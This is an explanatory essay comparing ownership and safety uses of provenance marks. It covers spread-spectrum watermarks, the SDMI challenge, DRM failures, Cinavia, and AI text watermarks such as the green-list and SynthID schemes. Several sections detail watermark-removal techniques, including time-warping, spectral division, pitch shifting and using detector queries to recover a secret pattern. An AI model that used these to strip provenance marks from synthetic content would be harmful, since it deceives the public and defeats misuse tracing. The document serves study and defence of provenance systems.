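# Whether provenance technology built for ownership claims serves or undermines AI safety

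## What provenance marks are, and how ownership uses differ from safety uses

A provenance mark is information that someone attaches to a digital object, or hides inside it, so that others can later work out where the object came from. The object may be a photograph, a song, a page of text or an AI model. Papermakers in thirteenth-century Italy used the same idea. They shaped the wire in their moulds to make parts of each sheet thinner, and the pattern that showed against the light served as the mill's trademark. Digital watermarks followed in the early 1990s, mainly to protect media from unauthorised copying on a fast-growing internet, as Fernandez recounts in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). Cox and Miller, in *The first 50 years of electronic watermarking* (2002), also attribute that decade's interest largely to piracy.

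Research slowed in the 2010s and picked up after 2020 with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request. Much of the new demand has little to do with ownership. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark what their systems generate. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains its reasons for marking content in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). It says that people should be able to see where content comes from, and that marks can help expose disinformation campaigns and support election integrity.

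### Three families of mark

A *content watermark* is a signal hidden in text, an image, audio or video. For example, when Anthropic's chatbot Claude writes a sentence about cold weather, "overcast" and "grey" might fit equally well, and a random number would normally settle the choice. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company now derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the watermark and no single word reveals it, but someone with the key can check whether hundreds of such choices fit the pattern.

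The second family concerns the model itself. A *model watermark* is a deliberate change to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or to its behaviour, made so that its owner can recognise it. A company that licenses one model to two customers, for example, can reorder and rescale the weights so that both copies compute exactly the same thing from different numbers. If a copy then turns up on a file-sharing site, the company can tell whose it was. Fernandez developed a method of this kind. A *model fingerprint* involves no such change: an examiner looks for traits that the model already has, much as a detective might identify a typewriter by its crooked "e". (In the media industry "fingerprint" has an older meaning, a short code computed from a file and looked up in a database.)

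A *signed provenance record* is stored in a file's metadata, separate from the content itself. A camera can attach a note of where a picture came from, with a cryptographic signature that fails verification if anyone alters the note. Claude attaches a similar note to image files it produces. Both follow C2PA, the main standard. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, so OpenAI puts both a watermark and a signed record on its images (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

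### Keys, detectors and errors

*Embedding* a watermark puts a signal into the content, and *detection* looks for that signal later, usually after the content has been compressed, cropped or edited. The simplest marks show only that they are present. Others carry a string of bits, such as a model version or a customer number. Content can carry more bits if it can be changed in more ways without spoiling it. Video can therefore carry many bits and text only a few, while a sum with one right answer can carry none because any change would make the answer wrong.

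The *key* is the secret that links writing a mark to reading it. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that most current AI schemes use the same key for both, so anyone who holds a working detector can also produce marked content.

The *detector* computes a score and compares it with a threshold. If the mark is a known string of 20 bits, an unmarked image will match each bit with probability one half, so all 20 will match by accident in about one in a million images. Editing may damage a bit or two, so the operator may decide to accept images that match at least 18 bits. This lets the detector tolerate some editing but raises the false alarm rate to about one in 5,000 unmarked images.

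The share of unmarked items that a detector wrongly reports as marked is its *false positive rate*. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI content, give a strict version. For any fixed piece of content *x*, the probability over a random choice of key that the detector answers "marked" must be at most ε:

Pr[Detect(*x*) = true] ≤ ε

The definition does not depend on assumptions about what human writing or photography looks like. This matters for fairness because a detector with a low error rate only on typical prose could make far more errors on, for example, the prose of people writing in a second language. The definition does not fully settle the matter, because the probability is taken over the choice of key and a deployed system may use one key for a long time. Susser and colleagues are therefore right to ask for studies of who gets flagged in practice.

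Whether a false positive rate is low depends on how much the detector has to check. Fernandez notes that one error in a thousand would produce millions of false detections a day at Facebook's scale. The rates for text are much worse. Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) that OpenAI's text watermark, introduced in October 2026, catches about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a target of 1% false positives. If a forum had 10,000 posts of that length and 100 of them came from the marked model, the detector would flag about 80 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged posts would be false positives.

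*Robustness* is how well a mark survives editing, whether innocent or deliberate. It has to be defined for a particular kind of change, since no mark survives if the text is replaced entirely. The 17% in Rijo's title is the share of OpenAI's passages that the detector still catches after a quarter of the words have changed.

*Forgery* is putting a valid-looking mark on something its supposed issuer never marked. Unlike a false positive, it is deliberate, so a detector that rarely produces false positives may still be easy to fool. A robust mark, one that survives editing, even helps the forger. Someone can ask a model for a harmless paragraph, change a few words to make it vile, and point to the watermark as proof that the company's model wrote it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that one test cannot be both robust and unforgeable in the strict sense. They propose two tests on the same mark.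 A tolerant test would find AI content, and an exact test, which accepts only verbatim output, would attribute text to a model.

### What safety work wants from a mark

Under the EU rules, marks are meant to tell people that content is synthetic. OpenAI has a public page where anyone can check an image or audio file for the company's marks. If the page finds none, it draws no conclusion, because marks can disappear and other companies' systems use different ones. A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate a release drafted by a person might mark it as AI text. This concern seems overstated for light proofreading, since Anthropic explains that a handful of corrections may be too few to detect. It is well founded for translation,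 because Claude chooses every word and so the whole text carries the mark. The detector also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Meta had the same problem with pictures, and changed its labelling policy after users complained that authentic photographs retouched with AI tools carried the label.

Misuse tracing means working back from a harmful output to the model, provider or account that produced it. A mark shared by all of a company's output can identify only the company. Identifying an account requires a recipient-specific mark, which differs for each customer. Susser and colleagues think such marks are realistic for video but much less so for text, and they warn that a mark that identifies a person can also be used for surveillance. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing about the user.

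Identifying leaked weights is the safety use closest to ownership. Whether the developer is concerned about a stolen asset or a dangerous system running without safeguards, it wants to know whether a model on someone else's server is its own. The same evidence is useful in both cases, though it does not get the model back.

The last use is measuring how much synthetic content circulates, and it is the one that Susser and colleagues recommend. They compare it to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. A university might ask what share of its students' essays came from AI, and change how it sets exams, without accusing anybody. A weak mark can serve here because known errors cancel out. If the detector catches 80% of marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and it flags a fraction *f* of a large sample, then the true share of marked posts is

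*p* = (*f* − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01)

If the detector flags 24.7% of a forum's posts, the formula gives a true share of 30%. But the formula uses the 80% detection rate, which holds only for unedited text. If every author had changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag only 5.8% of posts and the formula would give 6%, a fifth of the true share. Susser and colleagues reply, in effect, that few people will bother to remove a mark when no one faces punishment. That is plausible for deliberate removal, but people also rewrite text without trying to remove the mark, so the analyst still has to find out how often they do. The count also leaves out content from unmarked models.

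### Ownership and safety side by side

| Use | Who wants the mark present | Who wants it gone | Who must be able to read it | Does the search start from a suspect? | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership claim | The rightsholder | The copier | The rightsholder, and an expert or court in a dispute | Usually: a disputed copy of a known work | A wrongful claim, which the accused can contest | Lost income from one copy |
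| Telling people content is synthetic | Readers, platforms, regulators | Deceivers, and honest users who fear the label | Potentially everyone | No: any item may need checking | Human work labelled as machine-made | A fake passes as genuine |
| Tracing misuse to a model or account | Victims, investigators | The abuser, and users who value privacy | The provider, and investigators through it | It starts from an output, with the person unknown | An innocent customer under investigation | The abuser carries on |
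| Identifying leaked weights | The developer, and authorities worried about misuse | The thief, or whoever runs the copy | The developer, and an outside examiner if others must believe it | Usually: a particular model | A legitimate rival accused of theft | A stolen model stays in use unrecognised |
| Measuring synthetic content | Researchers, some platforms, regulators | Few individuals, but perhaps providers and platforms | An analyst with a representative sample | No: a sample of everything | An estimate too high, correctable if the rate is known | An estimate too low, correctable if the rate is known |

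The column on suspects matters because testing against more marks produces more false matches. A studio that tests a pirated film for its own 20-bit mark has a one in a million chance of a false match. An AI company that tests a harmful video against the 20-bit marks of ten million accounts should expect about ten to match by chance. A longer code fixes this if the medium has room for one.

Ownership and safety uses also differ in who needs access to the detector. A rightsholder can keep it private until a lawsuit. A label meant for the public does little good if the public can't check it, but anyone who can query a detector can also use it to test whether a mark has been removed. OpenAI opened its text detector to researchers first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, although its image checker is public.

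### Does AI turn the watermark upside down?

Susser and colleagues argue that labelling AI content inverts the watermark's traditional purpose. People used the old mark to establish that a thing was authentic and to connect it with an authority, so it had to be hard for counterfeiters to forge. An AI watermark signals that a thing is inauthentic, and it has to be hard to remove because some people will want to pass the thing off as human work. Susser and colleagues add that this makes an AI watermark the functional opposite of a digital signature, which ought to break when someone changes the document.

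This fits banknotes and the marks of paper mills very well, since nobody with a genuine banknote wants to scrape off the watermark, but it fits copyright marks badly. *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques*, a 1999 tutorial by Hartung and Kutter, defines a digital watermark as information embedded in the host data "such that it cannot be removed", and lists copyright protection among its applications. A pirate with a watermarked film wants the mark gone for much the same reason as a student with a watermarked essay. Film studios also gave each distributed copy its own mark to find whoever leaked it, which is a form of misuse tracing. So resistance to removal is an old requirement, and the record of copyright marks bears directly on whether AI marks can meet it.

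Forgery is still a concern in AI uses. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, thought evasion the more typical attack and was unsure how much forgery would matter, except perhaps where liability depends on which model produced something. Establishing that liability is the purpose of tracing. Forgery also affects labelling, because once the public trusts an AI mark, a politician caught on a genuine recording benefits from having one added. The inversion is best read as a shift of emphasis that holds for labelling, but much less for the other uses.

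Signed records suit ownership claims better than safety uses because they are hard to forge but easy to strip. They help a photographer who wants credit but do little against a deceiver who would rather have no record. Fernandez also concludes that signed metadata is better for authenticating real content than for tracing AI content in circulation.

AI labelling reverses the relation between the mark and whoever applies it. A studio marks its own property, keeps the key, pays for the search and collects if the search succeeds. An AI company marks text that its customer will use as their own. It does so because a law requires it, and mostly for the benefit of strangers. The mark may make the text worth less to the customer, and Anthropic says it has no bearing on who owns the output. The embedding methods and the statistics could stay almost the same despite this change. Secret keys, private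 detectors and the expectation that someone will pay for a search were all developed around an owner with something to protect, and whether each of them suits each safety use is an open question.

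## Copy-protection watermarks and why they failed

Copyright owners have used watermarks both as evidence and to control playback. When watermarks serve as evidence, an owner who finds a suspicious copy checks it for a mark in private. When they are used for control, a player in somebody's home checks everything it plays for marks and stops playback if it finds a protected work where there shouldn't be one. Researchers designed the most influential watermark for evidence, but the best-known failures came when the music and film industries turned to control.

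### A mark spread across the picture

In the mid-1990s a publisher could encrypt a film or a photograph, but the protection ended as soon as a customer decrypted it. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996), in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* and a fuller account in 1997, proposed a mark that would stay in the content after decryption and identify its owner, or even the buyer of a particular copy. Earlier schemes had often hidden the mark where nobody would notice it, for example in the last bit of each sound sample. In the patent on their method, *Method and system for inserting a spread spectrum watermark into multimedia data*, Cox, Kilian and Shamoon (2006) explain that an attacker can scramble those bits without any audible effect, and that compression tends to discard them anyway. Their method marks the parts of a picture whose loss a viewer would notice most, but changes each of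 them very little. The name "spread spectrum" comes from radio, where engineers spread a message over so many frequencies that it is barely detectable at any one of them.

To mark an image, the owner first converts it into frequencies. A list of numbers, called coefficients, then describes how much of each pattern the picture contains, from broad shading to fine texture. The owner takes the *n* largest coefficients, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, leaving out the one for average brightness, and draws *n* random numbers *w*₁ to *w*ₙ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These random numbers are the watermark. Each coefficient changes slightly:

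*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(1 + α*w*ᵢ)

In the 1997 work *n* was 1,000 and α was 0.1, so a typical coefficient changed by about a tenth. The owner then converts the coefficients back into a picture, which looks the same as before.

To test a suspect copy, the owner compares its coefficients with those of the original and solves the same equation for the watermark. The result is a list *w*\*, which is a damaged version of *w* if the copy carries the mark. The score measures how well the two lists agree:

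sim(*w*, *w*\*) = (*w* · *w*\*) / √(*w*\* · *w*\*)

The dot means multiplying two lists term by term and adding the results. If the copy is unrelated to *w*, the top of the fraction is a sum of independent random terms, and dividing by the square root gives it a variance of exactly 1. The score then follows a standard normal distribution whatever *w*\* is, and it exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million tests. An undamaged mark scores about √1000, or 32.

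Removing such a mark without knowing *w* is hard. If an attacker adds random noise *s* times as large as the mark, the expected score falls to about √(1000/(1 + *s*²)), which reaches 5 only when *s* is a little over 6. Noise that large changes each of the thousand most important numbers in the picture by about 60%, which ruins the picture.

Cox and colleagues report that their detector picked out the right mark from 100 random candidates, and that marks survived image compression at a quality setting of 5%. A test with 100 candidates is too small to confirm an error rate of one in millions. That rate comes from the argument about the normal distribution, which holds as long as the owner chose *w* before seeing the suspect copy.

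The method also requires *w* to stay secret, since anyone who knows it can subtract it, and requires the tester to have the original picture. An owner preparing a lawsuit can easily meet both conditions, but a music player can't, because it has no original to compare with and has to contain whatever secret the detection requires.

### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of more than 200 companies from the music, electronics and technology industries, formed in 1998 as MP3 files were spreading. People compressed songs before putting them on the internet, so SDMI wanted portable players to reject songs that had been compressed. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues worked out the likely design from SDMI's call for proposals. A marked song would carry a robust signal that survives compression and a fragile signal that doesn't.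 A player would reject the song if it found the robust signal but the fragile one was damaged.

In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to try to remove four candidate watermarks, lettered A, B, C and F, within about three weeks. For each watermark, entrants received three two-minute clips: a song without the mark, the same song with the mark, and a different song with the mark. They had to make the mark in the third clip undetectable without changing how the clip sounded. They could submit attempts to an online detector, which reported whether they had succeeded. SDMI released no documentation of how the marks worked and no embedding or detection software.

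A team from Princeton, Rice and Xerox defeated all four, as the online detector confirmed.

| Watermark | What the team found in the marked audio | What removed the mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pairs of faint echoes, with delays that changed every fiftieth of a second in a repeating pattern | Measuring how marking had changed the first song and reversing that change in the other |
| B | Narrow gaps in the spectrum near 2,800 and 3,500 Hz | Filling the gaps with random values |
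| C | Short bursts of sound around 1,350 Hz | Shifting the pitch by about a quarter-tone, or filtering out that band |
| F | No pattern reported | Stretching and squeezing time by up to 0.6 milliseconds |

SDMI's secrecy about its methods protected very little. The attack on A needed almost no understanding of the watermark. The team cut both versions of the first song into short frames, computed the spectrum of each frame, and divided the marked spectrum by the unmarked one. This showed how much marking had changed the signal at each frequency. They then divided the frames of the other song by the same amounts, and the detector no longer found a mark. They identified the echoes only afterwards. By then they knew enough to search for a patent, and they found a matching one owned by a company that had become part of the watermarking firm Verance.

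The attack on F is in some ways more worrying for a designer, because the team had developed the time-warping function while working on A. Listeners hardly notice if a song drifts by half a millisecond over a few seconds, but a detector that expects its signal at exact positions presumably can no longer find it.

SDMI objected that the attacks had damaged the sound, which an automatic detector could not properly judge. The objection is partly fair. Watermark C fell to attacks that also passed SDMI's listening test with "golden ears", people with unusually acute hearing, but Craver and colleagues concede that some debate remained about the others. They say they could refine those attacks if they had more marked music, though they have not shown this. The marks were probably weaker than the challenge suggested, because the entrants worked under worse conditions than a pirate would. They had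 three weeks, a licence that stopped them from using the clips afterwards, and no player to take apart. The rules also excluded repairing the fragile signal after compression while leaving the robust one alone, which might have been an easier attack.

A legal threat from the industry delayed the team's publication until 2001, and SDMI suspended its work that same year. Its former director, Leonardo Chiariglione, later explained that none of the submitted technologies had met the original requirements, such as being inaudible to listeners with very acute hearing.

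### Why a pair and a detector gave so much away

Two minutes of CD-quality sound contain more than five million samples per channel, and a watermark is a faint change somewhere among them. An attacker who has only the marked song must guess which features belong to the music and which to the mark, but one who also has the original can isolate the mark by subtraction or division. If the embedder changes every song in much the same way, what the attacker learns from one song works on the next. Copy-control marks are likely to have this weakness because millions of players must detect the same kind of signal.

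Real pirates would often have had both marked and unmarked copies of the same recording. If a label added a watermark to new pressings of an old album, anyone with the old CD could have compared it with a new one.

An attacker with access to the detector can also test each attempt, starting with light damage and stopping as soon as the detector's result changes.

An attacker can also use a detector to recover the secret pattern one component at a time. If the detector adds up correlations, as in the method of Cox and colleagues, the attacker first degrades a marked file until its score is just above the threshold, then nudges each component up or down. When a nudge makes the detector stop reporting a mark, the secret pattern at that component has the opposite sign to the nudge. Working through 1,000 components takes a few thousand queries, while guessing all the signs at once would mean searching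 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

Some researchers hoped to fix this by giving the detector a different key from the embedder, much as cryptography lets anyone verify a signature that only one person can make. Miller concluded in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* (2002) that separate keys are not enough. The public must be able to detect the mark but not remove it, and some systems with separate keys don't achieve this. One reason is that the nudging attack uses only the detector's reports, so it works regardless of which key produced them.

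### The case against a detector in every player

Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers turned such problems into a general argument in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, presented in 2002. They use "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs that friends lend each other. They assume that some users will always be able to get a copyable version of anything widely distributed, that users will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link those users. A bill then before the US Senate would have moved towards compulsory watermark detection in consumer devices, and the engineers thought such a scheme would fail even if the law required it.

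Part of their argument is commercial. A player with a watermark detector can do everything a player without one can, except play certain files. Customers have no reason to prefer it, so manufacturers have no reason to build it unless forced to. Encryption does offer buyers something, because a device that can decrypt new films plays those as well as everything older devices could play. The companies involved found it hard even to choose a watermark. Stereophile's *No Agreement in Sight for Watermarking Issue* describes a working group of film studios, record labels, and electronics and computer companies that had been meeting intermittently on the problem.

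Watermarks also failed for technical reasons. Simple changes to a file could remove every watermark Biddle and colleagues knew of, or make it unreadable. A designer can make a detector more tolerant of such changes, but the detector then has to search through many possible distortions of each file, which soon takes too long. Most schemes also put the same secret key into every detector. Someone will eventually extract the key from one player, and it will then spread to everyone else through the darknet.

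Moving the detector doesn't help much. If it runs as software on a personal computer, the owner can replace the software. If it is in hardware, the manufacturer can't easily change it after a break. The engineers expected breaks within days, while people keep their equipment for years.

A system is vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by breaking one device also opens the others. Princeton CITP's *DarkNet* (2002) uses a similar phrase, "break once, infringe anywhere", for a different problem: a single unprotected copy of a film on a file-sharing network can supply everyone who wants it. New keys can defeat an old tool for breaking devices, but they don't affect copies already in circulation.

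Licensed DVD players held the keys to the discs' encryption. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a small program that could remove the encryption from any DVD on sale from then on. The code spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

The designers of AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, tried to learn from this by making keys replaceable. At the start of 2007, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was already citing a reported crack as support for the darknet argument. Within months, people across the web had posted a key for the discs then on sale. The administrators changed the key for later discs, and hobbyists soon published the new one too.

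Music CDs were harder still to protect, because they hold unencrypted sound that every CD player must be able to read. The record company Sony BMG released discs that installed software on the customer's computer to interfere with copying. About 22 million discs carried one of two such programs, XCP and MediaMax. Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, found flaws in both that weakened the protection and exposed customers to security and privacy risks. One program hid itself inside the operating system, a technique known as a rootkit, and unrelated malicious software exploited the flaws. A public outcry in late 2005 led to lawsuits and the recall of millions of discs.

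The Sony BMG software shows what happens when copy protection has to work against the owner of the machine it runs on, although it did not depend on a watermark. Customers would have removed the program if they had noticed it and known how, so its makers had a reason to make it hard to notice and remove, just as malware writers have.

### Where protection held up better

Biddle and colleagues' conclusion depends on how quickly and widely unlocked copies spread, a condition that summaries of their argument often leave out. They say that if copies reached every interested person instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be useless, but if people could share only within small isolated groups, even weak DRM would work very well. Real networks fall somewhere between, and they call for measurements of how fast copies spread. They also acknowledge that DVDs sold better than anyone in the industry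 had hoped, even though their encryption was broken.

Later events fit this more moderate version. EFF thought people might remember 2008 as the year online music gave up DRM, while other industries kept it. Film and television streaming services still encrypt what they send, and can do so profitably because subscriptions are cheap and convenient and most customers would rather pay than look for a pirated copy. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that sellers would have to compete with the darknet on price and convenience. The survival of DRM in streaming is therefore good evidence that it can be worth its cost to a business, but weak evidence that it can stop a determined copier.

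The best test of compulsory watermark detection came later, with Cinavia. Verance, the firm connected with SDMI's watermark A, developed it for film soundtracks, and from 2012 all new consumer Blu-ray players had to detect it. One mark, used in cinema soundtracks, identified copies recorded in a cinema. Another, used on commercial discs, meant that the disc should also contain an AACS key, and if the key was missing the player treated the disc as a copy. In either case the player stopped the film or muted the sound.

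Cinavia avoided some of the difficulties that Biddle and colleagues had foreseen. Manufacturers needed an AACS licence to sell machines that played commercial Blu-ray discs, and the licence required them to include the detector, so no legislature had to mandate a feature that buyers did not want. In 2012 manufacturers paid between $10,000 and $300,000 for the right to include the detector, while distributors paid four cents per marked disc.

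The mark itself was also tough. It carried only about three bits every 15 seconds, which left room for extensive repetition and error correction. Verance designed it to survive compression and even re-recording through a microphone. The company released Cinavia in 2010, and a maker of disc-copying software published a removal method in August 2013. That method cut out the stretches of sound that carried the signal and left audible gaps, which further processing could try to fill. Another reported method lowered the pitch by 13%, which listeners could easily hear. The mark therefore held for years, whereas Biddle and colleagues had expected days.

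People got around the players instead. From January 2013, several companies sold software that used bugs in Blu-ray players to prevent the warning from appearing, without altering the mark. Anyone could also play the file with a program that had no detector. It is hard to tell how much copying Cinavia prevented, because people who gave up left no record. The darknet argument conflates two claims. In Cinavia's case, the claim that people will avoid the detector was right, but the claim that marks are easy to strip was too pessimistic, at least for a two-hour soundtrack.

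Recipient-specific marks did better in principle, as Biddle and colleagues said at the time. (They call this "fingerprinting", in another sense of the word.) The publisher looks for the mark only if a copy turns up where it shouldn't, so no player needs a detector and no key has to leave the publisher's office. A leaker who tries to remove the mark also can't check whether the attempt worked. *Safeguarding Digital Library Contents and Users*, an IBM article from 1997, adds a privacy argument: a buyer who keeps the work private reveals nothing, so only people who redistribute it risk being identified. Biddle and colleagues still had doubts, because several buyers could combine their copies to damage the marks, courts had no experience with this kind of statistical evidence, and making each copy different would be expensive.

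Film studios use such marks on screeners, the advance copies sent to reviewers and awards voters. The method can work. In 2004, marks in leaked films led investigators to the actor Carmine Caridi, a member of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who had been passing screeners to an acquaintance. The Academy expelled him, but screeners kept leaking. When investigators traced a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a film executive in 2015, the executive denied having seen the disc. The mark identified the person to whom the studio had addressed the copy, but other people may handle a disc before it reaches the addressee. A few successful traces also don't establish how often tracing succeeds, since leaks that investigators can't trace attract less attention.

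### Lessons to test on AI marks

DRM had to hide a secret from the people who owned the device that contained it. AI companies usually embed watermarks on their own servers, so only some of the lessons from DRM apply to AI.

| Lesson from copy protection | How to test it on AI marks | Does it depend on the user controlling the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a detector makes removal cheaper | Give two teams the same marked files, and only one team a detector; compare the quality they lose and the queries they use | No: SDMI ran its detector on its own server |
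| Marked and unmarked versions of one item expose the mark on others | Estimate the mark from some pairs, then try to remove it from outputs outside that sample | No: it depends on whether the embedder treats different items alike |
| A secret stored in many detectors leaks | Release a detector that runs on users' machines and record how long its key stays secret | Yes: a detector that stays on a server does not expose its key in this way |
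| People avoid a product that restricts them | Measure whether customers move to unmarked models when a provider starts marking | Partly: they need an alternative, which may be a model on their own computer |
| One person's break soon serves everybody | Try a published removal tool on new outputs, on a new key and on other companies' marks | Partly: the user must be able to edit the file |
| A recipient mark finds the recipient, who may not be the culprit | Compare the accounts that marks point to with what investigators later establish | No |

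The lesson about avoidance also applies to AI, but there the feature users want to avoid is the mark rather than the detector. Nobody wanted a Blu-ray player that looked for Cinavia, but many people might want a browser that flags synthetic pictures, because that detector helps the person using it. Users can avoid the mark by choosing a generator that doesn't add one. Those who run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, are in much the same position as the owner of a personal computer in 2002. If separate code adds the mark after the model produces its output, they can delete that code.

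"Break once, infringe anywhere" describes two problems, the spread of unprotected copies and the spread of tools for making them. One unlocked copy of a film could satisfy everyone who wanted that film, but removing the watermark from one synthetic photograph doesn't help someone pass off a different one. The spread of copies therefore matters less for AI content, except when a single fake reaches a large audience, while the spread of tools matters as much as before. A leaked or published model that produces unmarked output combines both problems, because anyone can copy it and each copy can produce any number of unmarked files.

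Copy protection could also tolerate failures that some safety uses can't. A studio might lose a tenth of its sales to copying and still make a good profit, so the protection only had to keep most customers from copying. If nine in ten synthetic images keep their watermarks, that may be enough to estimate how many there are, but the remaining tenth may include most of the images made to deceive. A useful trial would therefore measure removal separately for ordinary users and for people with a strong reason to remove the watermark.

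## Watermarks in AI-generated text, images and audio

Copy-protection marks were added to finished works. An AI company can also mark text while a model is producing it, because a language model picks many of its words partly at random and the company controls the source of that randomness.

### From stolen services to misuse

In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) developed a way for a company to recognise its own systems' output, and tried it on machine translation. Translation systems learn from text on the web, and as public translation services spread, more of that text came from machines. A company that could recognise its own output could keep it out of the next round of training. Like other early work on marking machine-written text, this had little to do with deception.

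By 2022 some researchers were more concerned about theft. Companies sold translation and summarisation as online services, and a rival could send in many texts, collect the answers and train an imitation on them. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a mark that would show up in the imitation. An earlier scheme had replaced certain words with synonyms wherever they appeared, which a careful rival could notice by comparing word frequencies. CATER makes the replacement depend on grammar, so that each word stays about as common overall as before. For example, it might replace "region" with "area" after a pronoun but not after "the". The owner queries the suspect model and tests whether its word choices follow the hidden rules more often than expected by chance.

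This test pools evidence from many answers, so the owner never has to reach a verdict on a single passage. Schemes aimed at misuse usually have to judge individual passages. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) were concerned about election manipulation by bots, fake news and cheating on coursework, and wanted to keep synthetic text out of training data. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson dates a different scheme, worked out at OpenAI, to autumn 2022. The Stanford Mathematics Research Center's announcement of an Aaronson lecture a year later, *Neurocryptography* (2023), lists propaganda, fraud, academic cheating and copyright violation as the misuses to prevent, so ownership was still a concern.

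### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method adds a few steps each time the model chooses a token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes a token more likely.
2. The software uses the previous token, and a secret key if the operator wants one, to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The split changes with the previous token.
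4. The software adds a fixed bonus δ to every green score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token.

With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies a green token's weight by *e*², or about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's chance rises from 50% to 88%. If the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance of following "Barack" and "Obama" is red, its chance falls only to 99.3%. The bonus therefore has a large effect when several tokens are plausible and very little when one is nearly certain.

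The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recreates the lists from the text itself and counts the green tokens. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the score is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark when *z* exceeds 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000.

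With γ = 0.5, an unmarked 200-token passage should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. The table starts from a marked passage with 140.

| 200-token passage | Expected green tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Marked and unedited | 140 | 5.7 |
| One half replaced with a block of unmarked text | 120 | 2.8 |
| Half the tokens replaced at scattered positions | 110 | 1.4 |
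| Unmarked | 100 | 0 |

About one in 100 million unmarked passages would score 5.7 by chance. After the block replacement the score is 2.8, well under the threshold, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would wrongly flag about one unmarked passage in 430. Scattered changes do more damage because each token's list depends on the token before it. A new word disrupts the signal at its own position and the next, so only about a quarter of the positions keep their signal.

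A longer text can make up for this. Because *z* grows with the square root of *T*, an 800-token text that is half unmarked scores 5.7 again.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 continuations of news text with OPT-1.3B, a small model by current standards. At 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few plausible options, typically because it was reproducing memorised human text. They also found that repeated phrases can cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from that one pairing. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

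The method still works on newer models, though it degrades the text somewhat. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (Ceppi and Sanchez, 2026), by researchers at the European Commission, used it as the baseline for a faster version. On the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the same settings gave an average *z* of 5.8 and raised perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another model to predict, from about 5.4 to 6.4. A bonus of 5 raised *z* to 10.3 and perplexity to 9.4.

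Their data also show why an operator should measure the false positive rate instead of relying on the formula. In one variant of the method, scores on unmarked text had a standard deviation of 1.26 instead of 1. If those scores otherwise followed a bell curve, a threshold of 4 would produce over ten times as many false positives as the formula predicts.

### Marks that leave the odds unchanged

Aaronson's scheme does not use the bonus. The key and the preceding words give every possible next token a number *r* between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The scheme then chooses the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Between two equally likely tokens, it favors the one with the higher number. The exponent penalizes unlikely tokens just enough that, if the numbers were truly random, each token would be chosen with probability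 *p*, as in ordinary sampling. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) gives the rule in an equivalent logarithmic form.

The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). A token chosen without the key contributes 1 on average. When the key is used, a token chosen from two equally likely candidates contributes 1.5 on average, and one chosen from four contributes about 2.1. If there was only one candidate, the token contributes 1, the same as in unmarked text. The drawback is that the same prompt with the same key gives the same answer every time.

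Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each word through a knockout tournament instead of a single contest. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with eight entrants. The software draws them from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. It then uses the key and the last four tokens to assign every word a 0 or a 1 for each round. The entrants compete in pairs, and the one with the higher value advances, with ties broken at random. After three rounds, one word is left.

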